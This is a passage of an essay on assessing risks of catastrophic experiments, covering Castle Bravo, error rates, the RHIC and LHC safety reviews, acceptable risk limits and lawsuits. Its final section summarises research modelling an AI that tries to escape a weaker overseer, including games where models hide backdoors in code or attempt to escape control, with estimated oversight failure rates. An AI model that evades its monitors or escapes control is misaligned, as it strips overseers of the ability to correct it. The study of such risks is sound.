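In fact the explosion lifted about 10 million tons of pulverised coral, much of it into a stratospheric cloud that spread to about 100 miles across. The larger particles fell out within hours. Potentially lethal fallout reached the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, in less than five hours. Each of the three margins had enlarged the danger zone, but the model they adjusted left out most of the source of the fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the inhabited atolls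 would have been contaminated even if the yield had been as predicted, because the size of such a cloud does not depend strongly on the yield.

Harold Plank, who directed the aircraft that sampled the Mike cloud, had warned in July 1953 that some fallout might have come from the cloud's upper part. The planners did not regard it as proven that particles would stay trapped in the stratosphere. But they reasoned that any particles from that height would take more than 12 hours to land, and would by then be too scattered and too weakly radioactive to be dangerous.

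The fallout overexposed about 665 islanders. According to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*, the health effects were serious and long-lasting, and Rongelap became uninhabitable. The fallout also fell on a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23. The boat's radio operator died that September. Ord and colleagues attribute his death to radiation, but Kunkle and Ristvet, who worked for Los Alamos and a US defence agency, cite American doctors who thought his medical treatment was the more likely cause.

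### Error rates

To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues began with retractions, where a journal withdraws a paper. Among biomedical papers, the rate was about 6 in 100,000. Under a statistical model, the estimated rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They took this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cited a finding that 62 per cent of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were due to honest error.

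The retraction rate has risen since then. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined 107 million papers from 1992 to 2021 and found that the proportion retracted doubled about every 5.6 years. It reached 0.12 per cent for papers published in 2021, about 19 times the older figure, although the two come from different databases. Earlier studies found between 2 and 8 retractions per 10,000 papers, and *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) attributes such differences to the subjects, samples and periods that researchers chose.

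Much of the increase in retractions has little to do with honest mistakes, so the newer figures are weak support for a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000. Venturini and colleagues cite large studies that attribute most biomedical retractions to misconduct. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), from the publisher MDPI, reports that retractions due to paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, rose in 2025. Retraction rates in China and India are also about 4.5 times the world average, while the rate in the United States is a fifth of it. Because retraction rates vary so much with fraud and local practice, they are a poor guide to whether a well-known group of physicists has made an honest mistake.

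Hospital records give a more direct measure of arithmetic errors. In studies published between 2005 and 2008, a median of about 5 per cent of drug administrations involved an error, and between 15 and 40 per cent of those errors were in the dose. Staff therefore got the dose wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, even though a patient's life might depend on it. Ord and colleagues thought that people who estimate risks would be more reliable, but not by many powers of ten, and suggested a rate of 1 mistake per 1,000 simple calculations.

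Small error rates add up in a long argument. They counted about 30 steps in the paper by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz that used supernovae to limit the danger from strangelets. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3 per cent.

At 1 in 1,000 per step, it is about 3 per cent. The paper's upper bound on the risk was 2 in a billion per year, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in a single step would exceed it. But this comparison assumes that any error makes the whole argument worthless. An error that changed the supernova rate by a factor of ten would change the bound only by a factor of ten.

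Safety papers are a better reference class than drug charts, though there are few of them. The two main papers on RHIC contained several mistakes, including Jaffe and colleagues' error about the strength of gravity and Dar and his co-authors' misreading of their own bound. Kent found further mistakes in how successive versions stated the probabilities. Both papers also overlooked the observer selection effect. If any mistake counts as a failure, both papers failed, but none of these mistakes turned out to hide a real danger. The chance of a fatal flaw must be much lower than the chance of any flaw, but two papers are too few to show how much lower.

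### What computer-checked proof can remove

A mistake in well-known physics can survive for two decades. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, set out to translate a widely cited 2006 paper into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The paper studied a popular extension of the Standard Model with a second set of Higgs fields, and its main theorem gave a test for whether the energy of these fields has a lower limit. Tooby-Smith chose the paper because he expected the work to be easy and an error to be unlikely, but he found that the theorem was false.

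The mistake was to check each direction in the space of possible fields separately. In any one direction, the energy has the form aK + bK², where K measures the strength of the fields and a and b depend on the direction. The 2006 test required b to be positive or, if b was zero, a not to be negative. This guarantees a lowest energy in each direction, which is −a²/4b when a is negative and b is positive. But as the direction changes, b can shrink towards zero faster than a², and the lowest energy then falls without limit. Tooby-Smith found fields that behave this way and pass the 2006 test.

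Tooby-Smith believes that this is the first non-trivial error found in a physics paper by this method. The paper was also one of the first research papers in physics that anyone had tried to check this way, which suggests that there are many more errors to find. However, the mistake affects only cases on the border between stable and unstable, and he expects it to have little effect on later work. Like the mistakes in the RHIC papers, it is evidence that flaws are common and that many do little damage.

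Computers can now check even long and difficult arguments. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI solved one of the most famous problems about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026 and wrote its full results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Physicists could now hope to check the mathematics of a collider safety argument in the same way. That would remove nearly all errors of calculation, including gaps in the logic, provided the Lean statements mean what the physicists intended.

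Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a theory or model, but not that the theory or model is adequate. For example, it can confirm what follows from the equations of fluid flow, but those equations treat water as continuous, whereas real water consists of molecules. If the planners of Bravo had checked their fallout forecast in Lean, it could have confirmed that debris from the 15-mile-wide column they assumed would miss the inhabited islands, but not that the column would be that wide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a calculation error, the same chance of a bad model, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad theory. Removing the calculation errors lowers the total chance of failure from about 0.21 per cent to 0.11 per cent.

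To guard against the other two kinds of error, Ord and colleagues recommend independent repetition, arguments based on different theories, and a "red team" to argue that the experiment is dangerous. They also suggest testing a model on smaller, more frequent accidents, which works only if the small cases resemble the large one. Before Bravo, Navy scientists scaled up the fallout from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada, and their result also put the inhabited atolls well outside the danger area.

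### The LHC inequality

Ord and colleagues then asked how reliable the LHC's safety argument would have to be. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the expected deaths from running the collider are at least 6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X). If L is the largest number of expected deaths that a decision-maker would accept, P(X) must be no more than L/(6.5 × 10⁹). Since P(X) is at least as large as the second term of the central formula,

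P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × L.

For illustration, they set L at 1,000 deaths, so the product must not exceed 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. They thought it very bold to put the chance of a serious flaw much below 1 in 1,000, but allowed 1 in 10,000 for the sake of argument. P(X|not A) must then be at most 0.15 per cent, or 0.015 per cent if the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000. They found no plausible combination of the three numbers that satisfied the inequality without substantial further argument, and concluded that the 2008 safety report should not be the last word.

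### If the argument is wrong, how likely is disaster?

The inequality depends most on P(X|not A), the term we know least about. Ord and colleagues considered it too bold to assume a value below 0.15 per cent without a good reason. But finding a mistake in a proof that strangelets are harmless only removes a reason for confidence; it doesn't make strangelets more dangerous. P(X|not A) should therefore be close to the probability a well-informed person would have given X before seeing the argument, adjusted for whatever the mistake reveals.

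That starting probability differs greatly between cases. Bravo was certain to produce a huge amount of fallout, and the safety argument concerned only where it would land. Once that argument failed, harm to people living nearby was quite likely. With colliders, nobody knows whether dangerous strangelets or stable black holes can exist. If the argument against them fails, several other things still have to be true before anyone is harmed.

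Giddings and Mangano's paper gave three successive arguments that black holes made at the LHC would be harmless. Even if all three fail, a disaster still requires the collider to make black holes, which it can do only if there are extra dimensions of the right kind. If a physicist gives that a 1 in 100 chance, P(X|not A) cannot exceed 1 per cent. The black holes must also grow fast enough to matter, and the failure of the safety arguments does not show that they would. If that has a 1 in 10 chance, P(X|not A) is at most 0.1 per cent, so the LHC passes the test of 0.15 per cent but fails the stricter test of 0.015 per cent.

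These numbers are invented, and the reasoning behind them could be wrong too. But that reasoning needs to be right only to within a factor of ten or so about probabilities near 1 in 1,000. The original safety argument had to exclude a risk of less than one in a million, which is much harder. Ord and colleagues were right that someone should have made this second argument. They did not show that it would fail, so their inequality does not establish that the LHC was too dangerous to run.

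The kind of mistake also matters. Suppose an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an arithmetic slip, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 10 million. Suppose it also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of resting on a bad theory, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. Slips then contribute a risk of 10⁻¹⁰ and bad theories contribute 10⁻⁸, so bad theories account for nearly all the danger even though they are a hundred times rarer. Drug charts are evidence about slips, and retractions are mostly evidence about fraud and visible mistakes. Neither shows how often the physics behind a safety argument is wrong in a way that would make a disaster possible.

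### Objections

One objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel. Physicists had described how strangelets and black holes might cause a disaster, so the risks of running the collider and leaving it off no longer cancelled. But this reply requires someone to judge how plausible a mechanism is, which is much the same as estimating P(X|not A). Dropping the pencil is safe because that probability is negligible, even if the argument for its safety is poor.

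The method also applies to itself, because the paper by Ord and colleagues might be flawed. They accept this and suppose that there is a 90 per cent chance that readers should take published risk figures at face value after all. In their example, the risk would then be

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is still a hundred times the reported figure. Even strong doubt about the method therefore changes its answer by only a factor of ten. This is a good defence of the formula but not of the numbers that go into it, since a different value of P(X|not A) can change the answer by far more. Their own account of Castle Bravo illustrates how little some errors matter. They were apparently wrong about lithium-7, but the test remains an example of a serious failure by experts who knew that the stakes were high.

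People sometimes cite lotteries as proof that tiny probabilities can be trusted, and Ord and colleagues agree that they can be. When players choose six numbers out of 49, a ticket has about a 1 in 14 million chance of winning the jackpot. The chance that the machine is faulty or the draw is crooked must be much greater than that, but such a fault is no more likely to favour one ticket than any other. For someone who knows nothing about the fault, the ticket's chance of winning if there is one, P(X|not A), is therefore also about 1 in 14 million, so the possibility of error doesn't change the estimate. Lottery operators can also check their figures against thousands of past draws. A collider's safety argument has no such record, and if it is wrong, disaster could be more likely than the reported figure, even if still unlikely.

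### Very high and moderate estimates

Doubt about an argument can also lower an estimate. Suppose someone argues that a catastrophe is 99.9999 per cent certain. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is, then

P(X) = 0.999999 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 95.5 per cent.

The chance of escape rises from one in a million to 4.5 per cent, a 45,000-fold increase. The criticism of confident safety assurances therefore also applies to confident predictions of doom.

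An estimate of 10 per cent is much less sensitive to flaws in the argument for it. If that argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the corrected probability lies between 9.99 and 10.09 per cent, whatever the value of P(X|not A). Even with a 1 in 10 chance of a flaw, it lies between 9 and 19 per cent.

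## How small a risk was acceptable, and who decided

Deciding whether an experiment should go ahead requires an acceptable risk limit, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a decision-maker would still proceed, even when the risk figure allows for every possible error. Adrian Kent wrote in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (*Risk Analysis*, 2004) that nobody seemed to have seriously examined what this limit should be. Physicists had called the risk from RHIC safely small without comparing it with the limits that governments set for other dangers.

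### From a tiny probability to 120 deaths

Kent multiplied the probability of the disaster by the number of people it would kill, which gives the expected deaths. From the rate of supernovae, the CERN theorists had derived an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the chance that ten years of RHIC would destroy the Earth. With six billion people alive, this allows

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

For one person, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is trivial. Kent compares it to an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. The expected number of deaths is large because everyone on Earth would run the risk at once. The Brookhaven reviewers' bounds, based on the Moon's survival, allow anything from an eighth of an expected death to 60,000, depending on the assumptions.

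He argued that a risk with 120 expected deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain ones. This follows from two standard principles of risk analysis: people prefer a known loss to a gamble with the same average loss, and the harm of losing lives grows at least in proportion to their number. He imagined that RHIC was certain to kill 120 members of the public, for instance through a radiation leak. He thought no government would have approved it, and he guessed that most people would put the acceptable number of deaths at about ten or fewer. Governments approve roads and power stations that they expect to kill some people, but the people at risk usually benefit from them.

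Álvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN theorists, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But expected deaths are a normal measure of risk, and multiplying is misleading only if someone takes the resulting 120 deaths as a forecast.

### From nuclear waste to 10⁻¹⁵ a year

For a stricter comparison, Kent turned to the rules for burying solid nuclear waste in the United Kingdom. The National Radiological Protection Board required the yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed to be below 1 in 100,000, and wanted operators to go on reducing it until it was below 1 in a million. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent therefore took the policy to mean that a yearly risk above 10⁻⁶ of killing about five people is unacceptable. If the limit falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, the limit for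 killing everyone is

10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

The CERN theorists' bound was 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, two million times higher.

The limit falls much further if future generations count. The same radiation policy gave people at any future time at least as much protection as people alive now. Kent supposed that about 10 billion people, each living a hundred years, might inhabit the Earth for another billion years. The number of lives at stake is then

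10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷,

or ten million times the present population, and the limit drops to 10⁻²² a year. He admitted that it is unclear who suffers the loss when people are never born. To test their own view, he suggested, readers could ask whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the planet habitable. The immediate deaths are nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes is giving weight to future people.

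Waste policy is a demanding standard because engineers can often make a waste store safer at a reasonable cost, and regulators accept higher risks where safety costs more. Kent claimed only that the RHIC bounds were inconsistent with "at least some established policy", which is true.

### Compton's limit

Arthur Compton's reported limit of three in a million, for which Pearl Buck's article is the only source, was far looser. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so the limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. Using Kent's estimate of future lives, it allowed an expected loss of 300 billion lives.

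The Second World War killed more than 20,000 people a day on average. Someone who counted only people then alive could have accepted 7,000 expected deaths if the bomb was likely to shorten the war by even a day. But Compton's stated reason for building the bomb was the fear of Nazi rule, and Germany had surrendered ten weeks before Trinity. If future people are counted too, the expected deaths exceed the lives saved, because no plausible shortening of the war would have saved 300 billion lives.

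The figures of 7,000 and 120 also mean different things. The RHIC physicists thought the true risk was far below their bound, and probably zero. Compton, if Buck reported him correctly, would have gone ahead even if he had believed the true risk was just under three in a million.

### Replies to the arithmetic

Kent himself stressed that the true risk may be far below an upper bound. He argued that people who rely on a bound alone should ask whether they would still proceed if the risk were that high. That is the right test when there is no other evidence, but the RHIC reviewers also had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets were impossible.

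If a physicist gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the theoretical case is wrong, and thinks the risk is zero if it is right, the expected deaths allowed by the supernova bound fall from 120 to 0.12. To get the risk below the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, the chance that the theory is wrong would have to be less than 1 in 2 million. Theory can plausibly bring expected deaths below one, but meeting the radiation standard takes more confidence than the record of scientific error supports. Both calculations assume that the bound would still hold if the theory failed. Kent pointed out that the bound depends on theory too, and that nobody had published a careful argument combining the bound with the theoretical case.

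Others objected that he had left out the benefits. RHIC would add to basic knowledge and might lead to a discovery that saved lives, in which case a delay would also lead to deaths. Kent replied that anyone who would refuse to run RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people has already taken its benefits into account. He accepted that benefits might justify running a risk, but not that they could justify calling it negligible.

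Some people at CERN and Brookhaven favoured the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk. An asteroid 10 kilometres across strikes the Earth about once in 100 million years, but some people might survive, so the test puts the limit at about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent answered that the fact that everyone dies eventually would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year. The supernova bound was twice the asteroid test's limit, so it would not clearly have passed anyway.

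### Putting a price on extinction

Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge, tried to weigh costs and benefits directly in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Johnson sets out the calculation. Posner valued RHIC's practical benefits at $250 million a year, a figure he "plucked" from the air and thought generous, and assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting for delay. Over ten years, the net benefit was

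$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (10⁻⁶ × $500 trillion) = −$100 million,

where the first two figures are the discounted benefits and the costs of building and running the machine. Posner concluded that RHIC was probably not worth the risk.

Johnson changed two inputs to values he considered equally reasonable. With benefits of $350 million a year and each life valued at $35,000 instead of $50,000, he calculated a gain of $1.1 billion. He also disputed the value placed on a life. Wages for dangerous jobs suggest that workers value their lives at about $5 million, but Posner argued that people demand disproportionately little to accept very small risks. Johnson replied that an unlikely death is just as bad as a likely one.

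If Posner had used the CERN theorists' bound, 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, the expected loss would have been $10 million, far less than RHIC's net benefit of $400 million, and the collider would have been worth running. But with the same bound and a value of $5 million per life, the expected loss is $600 million, which exceeds the benefit. Johnson concluded that the method is little help in such cases. The calculations do show that the answer depends on the probability of disaster, which nobody knew, and the value of a life, which people disagreed about.

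### How the Brookhaven authors changed their wording

The first version of the RHIC review, from 1999, said that theory "firmly excluded" a strangelet disaster and that the evidence from nature could "decisively rule out" one. According to Kent, it also said the supernova bound on the risk was 10⁸ times lower than safety required. That implies a safety threshold of about one dangerous strangelet every five years.

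Jaffe and colleagues removed these judgements of the bounds after Kent objected, and thanked him in the revised version. There they wrote that they did not attempt to decide what risk was acceptable or to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity. They relied ultimately on physics arguments that they believed excluded a dangerous event "beyond any reasonable level of concern".

Kent thought the revision was an adequate scientific response but a poor way to treat the public. As he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again or to tell journalists that the case had changed. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version, and Johnson cited it from there in 2009.

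Kent also wrote that the revised case, resting on theory alone, was not the one the physicists had originally made. That is only partly fair. The first version had already said that theory excluded the disaster, but it had also offered the evidence from nature as a second sufficient reason, and the physicists no longer defended it as one. Their revision also did not say how much risk was acceptable. The laboratory had relied on their assurance, and they now said that setting a limit was not their task.

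### Who asked, who answered and when

The table compares how the question of safety arose in the three main cases. The LHC column refers to the 2008 review.

| | Trinity | RHIC | LHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pressed the question | Teller, a physicist on the project | A magazine reader, then the press | Journalists and members of the public |
| Who answered it | The project's own theorists | Four physicists chosen by the laboratory's director | Five physicists, four from CERN's theory division |
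| What outsiders could read before the start | Nothing | The full report | The full report and the paper behind it |
| When the review took place | From 1942, before Los Alamos opened | 1999, as engineers prepared the finished machine for use | 2007 to 2008, shortly before the start |

Only the bomb's builders raised the danger themselves, and they did so when they could still easily have stopped. In the summer of 1942 the bomb was still only an idea, and Compton said he had been prepared to give it up. By July 1945 the project had spent well over a billion dollars, and there is no sign that anyone considered calling off the test because it might ignite the atmosphere.

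The colliders' safety reviewers began work much later in the projects. Jaffe and colleagues saw no reason to "delay the commissioning" of RHIC, which was already built. CERN had decided to build the LHC in the 1990s, and by 2008 the hardware had cost at least $10 billion, by Johnson's estimate. Johnson quotes Stephen Breyer, who as an appeals judge warned of a human instinct "not to tear down projects once they are built".

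All the reviewers had some stake in the result. The bomb's theorists wanted to build the weapon, and Teller already wanted a larger one. Johnson writes that three of the four RHIC reviewers were experimental physicists who planned to work at the collider. The correct number seems to be two, since Wit Busza and Jack Sandweiss worked on experiments there but Jaffe and Wilczek are theorists. The three CERN theorists who defended RHIC worked for a laboratory that was planning similar collisions. Steven Giddings, the outside author of the main paper on black holes at the LHC, had already secured a visiting post at CERN, which he held in 2009. Johnson remarks that it would be a scandal if a drug company sold a medicine on the word of five employees who had relied on the work of one employee and one scientist who was about to take a visiting post there.

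The reviewers would have died in a disaster too, so they had no reason to hide a large risk. But Johnson thinks they might have accepted a small risk that the public would not, because they stood to gain more from the experiment. He cites the RHIC reviewers' remark about "a comfortable margin of error", which he took to refer to a risk of 1 in 5,000. Kent later corrected that figure to about 1 in 10,000 after Johnson queried it. If Kent is right that the reviewers misunderstood their own bound, their remark doesn't show that they were willing to take such a risk.

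A stake in the result can also influence honest work. Johnson cites a search for free quarks in which the measured charges matched theory well. When the physicists repeated the analysis blind, adding a random number to the data and removing it only at the end, the agreement disappeared.

### Was the RHIC review written to reassure?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, compared the RHIC review with LA-602 in June 2008. He thought LA-602 came from curiosity about whether a bomb could ignite the air, while the RHIC review was public relations. He blamed the difference on publicity. He argued that physicists who seriously discuss whether an experiment might end the world now put their whole field's funding at risk, so only a secret report can be honest.

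The wording of the two reports partly supports him. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the fall in their safety factor "disquieting" and ended by asking for more work. Jaffe and colleagues called the parameters for black holes "absurdly small" and told readers they could "rest assured" about vacuum decay. Physicists did worry about funding. Johnson quotes Michelangelo Mangano, Giddings's co-author, telling a conference in 2008 that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place".

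But the RHIC review disclosed many weaknesses in its own case. It admitted that theory could not give a firm bound on vacuum decay, described the assumptions under which the evidence from the Moon and the stars would be worthless, and included one bound that ruled out nothing. LA-602 also offered some reassurance, since its summary called a chain reaction in air impossible.

Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking LA-602 for decades, whereas Kent could correct the RHIC physicists within months because he could read their paper. In *History is always for someone and for some purpose*, part of the discussion of Yudkowsky's comparison on the blog Overcoming Bias, one reader doubted that secrecy explained the difference in style. The reader added that a secret system would require the public to trust scientists who get funding only if they find the risks acceptable, and thought it would be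 easier to persuade the public to tolerate frank discussion.

Giddings and Mangano's paper, which CERN released the same month, is evidence against Yudkowsky's broader claim that serious public analysis had become impossible. Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes never evaporate, and conceded that the Earth's survival was not enough to rule out danger. Others made stronger claims when they summarised the work. Johnson points out that the paper found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", that CERN's safety group changed this to "no conceivable danger", and that CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then wrote of "excluding any possibility" of danger. He also says that the committee was wrong to cite the survival of the Sun, but this goes too far, because Giddings and Mangano did use the Sun to rule out danger from charged black holes.

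In August 2008 John Ellis, a member of the safety group, gave a talk at CERN meant to supply "the ammunition" for convincing the public. He said the group would be proved right within weeks of the collider's start. But a trapped black hole might take thousands of years to do noticeable harm, so a few weeks without incident could not have proved the group right. Yudkowsky's charge therefore applies more to how the laboratories presented their safety studies than to the studies themselves.

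### The lawsuits

Opponents also went to court. Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had started the RHIC controversy, sued in 1999 and 2000 to stop that collider, and lost in 2001. In 2008 he and Luis Sancho, without a lawyer, sued the US Department of Energy in Hawaii over the LHC. They could not easily sue CERN there, so they argued that the American contribution to the collider required an environmental impact statement under US law. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because the government's part in the project was too small for that law to apply. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics. In 2010 an appeals court upheld her decision on the grounds that the US government did not control CERN, so the missing statement could not be the cause of the alleged danger.

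Johnson describes three legal challenges to the collider in Europe. A Swiss court dismissed one case because a treaty gives CERN immunity from legal proceedings in Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights refused a request to halt the start-up, in a short email that gave no reasons. In Germany, a plaintiff tried to make the government use its CERN membership to stop the collider from running at full power. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint in February 2010. It held that a general distrust of physical theory was not enough, however great the feared harm, and that she had to explain coherently how the damage could occur.

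None of the courts ruled on whether the collider was safe. The German court came closest to addressing that question, since it considered what a plaintiff must show. The Swiss and American cases failed on questions of jurisdiction and legal responsibility, and the European Court of Human Rights did not explain its refusal.

### How a court could weigh such a case

Johnson thought an American court could have gone further. CERN relied on computers at Fermilab, near Chicago, to process its data, which in his view gave Illinois courts authority over CERN. American judges rarely forbid an activity merely because it might cause an accident, but he found a precedent. In 1946 a railway in Kentucky tried to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because the ground might slide onto the track. Equal numbers of experts testified on each side. The trial judge refused to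 stop the company, but the appeals court reversed him, writing that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

Taken literally, "at whatever odds" would forbid almost everything. Also, landslides onto railways do happen, whereas nobody has ever observed a strangelet or a microscopic black hole, so a judge would still have to decide whether the danger was real enough to consider.

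The usual legal tests give judges little help in deciding whether to stop such an experiment. A US court can order a temporary halt if the plaintiffs raise serious questions and would suffer far more from a wrong decision than the defendant would. An alleged risk of ending the world always meets the second condition, so the outcome depends on whether the questions are serious, and few judges can follow the physics. Judges normally assess expert evidence by asking whether a theory can be tested and whether other scientists accept it. But the decisive test of the theory would be the experiment itself, and the scientists whose acceptance would count are the ones whose judgement is in dispute.

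Johnson proposed that judges examine how the physicists had reached their conclusion. A court could ask how new the underlying theory was, how likely the calculations and data were to contain mistakes, whether colleagues discouraged doubt, and who stood to gain. It could order the laboratory to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath. CERN did badly in his preliminary review. Physicists had changed their main argument against a black hole disaster twice in nine years. For five of the eight white dwarfs that supported the latest argument, Giddings and Mangano cited a single paper from 2007, by astronomers who could not have known that anyone would use their measurements to judge the safety of a collider.

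Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Physicists did not abandon the earlier arguments as completely as Johnson suggests. RHIC's energy is still too low to make black holes, and black-hole evaporation is still the first reason to expect no danger at the LHC. More importantly, signs of bias are a reason to trust a safety report less, but they do not show how dangerous the experiment is. A judge who discounts the report still has to estimate the chance of disaster some other way. If judges stopped every project whose reviewers had a stake in it, they would stop nearly all large experiments. Johnson knew this, and he took no position on whether the LHC should run. He thought the odds of a disaster were slim and wanted a court to decide after hearing both sides.

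### Proposals for reform

Kent recommended agreeing on acceptable risk limits before anyone proposes an experiment, so that physicists could not choose a standard their own project would meet. Choosing the number is difficult. Compton's limit, the asteroid test and Kent's two calculations range from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²², and no safety study could show that a project met the lowest of these. If a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, even a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ requires the chance of disaster to be below 10⁻¹² if the argument is flawed. Kent thought careful work could greatly reduce the bounds on risk, and that people should reconsider a strict limit only after showing that nobody could apply it. A looser limit, such as one expected death, would be easier to check and would still have ruled out relying on the supernova bound alone.

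He also wanted assessors with no stake in the experiment, and Posner favoured review by a public body outside the laboratories. Independent assessors are hard to find in particle physics, where, Johnson reports, about half the world's physicists in the field use CERN. Kent criticised CERN's theorists in a paper he wrote with CERN's financial support. Independence also does not guarantee competence. Otto Rössler, a German chaos theorist with no ties to CERN, calculated that black holes from the LHC might consume the Earth in little more than five years. Hermann Nicolai, a specialist in gravity at a Max Planck institute, found the argument invalid.

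In 2000 Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who had led the Pugwash disarmament conferences, proposed a way to use experts who do have a stake. A "blue team" would assess an experiment as objectively as possible while a "red team" tried to prove it dangerous. He had found that many colleagues cared more about how their words would affect the public than about complete objectivity, and he thanked several of them without naming them to avoid associating them with his doubts. Members of a red team would need less courage to raise doubts, because looking for danger would be their job.

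Something like this happened informally with RHIC. The CERN theorists looked for assumptions under which the evidence from the Moon would not hold, and other physicists then found a way around the evidence from supernovae. Both groups were convinced, or nearly convinced, that the collider was safe, yet they exposed real gaps in the bounds. They did so in the last months before the collider started, when there was little time to fill them.

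Kent therefore wanted the research done well in advance. For RHIC, he suggested further theoretical work and perhaps cautious early experiments to test the new physics before the full programme began. Changing the design or stopping the project would also be cheaper if the review took place before construction. CERN's Future Circular Collider is still a proposal, so its safety review could come before the decision to build it.

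## Estimates of catastrophe from AI

In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out the observer selection effect in the arguments for collider safety. In May 2025 Tegmark called on AI companies to follow the example of the builders of the atomic bomb and calculate the probability that people would lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every kind of thinking, before building it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told the Guardian in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). His own estimate of the probability was 90 per cent.

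Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology named this probability the Compton constant, after the limit Arthur Compton reportedly set on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Their paper gives Compton's limit as three in 100,000 and the Guardian gives it as one in three million, neither of which matches the figure in Pearl Buck's article.

### A contest between a guard and an escapee

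The calculation comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight means using a weaker AI that people trust to check a stronger one that they do not. The paper treats this as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and an AI that tries to get past it, called Houdini. Both have ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If Houdini's rating is d points higher, then

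Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Equal ratings give an even chance, and a gap of 400 points leaves the Guard with 1 chance in 11.

The group tested 14 language models in four games. In Mafia, five players try to find the one who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge hears two models defend opposite answers to a question. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape its makers' control. Each model already had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. The group calculated a rating for each model's skill at each game and fitted lines showing how that skill rises with general ability.

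Developers might be able to bridge a large gap in steps. A trusted model could check a slightly stronger one, which would then become trusted and check the next. Suppose the final AI is 400 points above the first overseer, skill at both guarding and escaping rises point for point with general ability, and guarding is easier than escaping by the equivalent of 400 points. A single check then succeeds half the time. If there are two checks, each across 200 points, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time and both succeed 58 per cent of the time, so the extra step helps. If guarding is no easier than escaping, the extra step lowers the chance of success from 9 to 6 per cent.

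With the fitted lines and the best number of steps, the overseers' chance of success across a 400-point gap was 51.7 per cent in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The Debate result is hardly better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by tossing a coin.

### Where the 90 per cent comes from

Tegmark's estimate of 90 per cent is close to the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames. Its reliability depends on the theory, the model and the calculation behind it, the three places where Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail.

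The theory behind *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* is less secure than its calculation. The formula is short enough to check by hand, and the AI conference NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2025. In the theory, one number describes how good a system is at guarding or escaping, and the difference between two such numbers determines the odds. This works well for chess players, who meet many similar opponents, but nobody has shown that it holds for an AI far beyond human ability.

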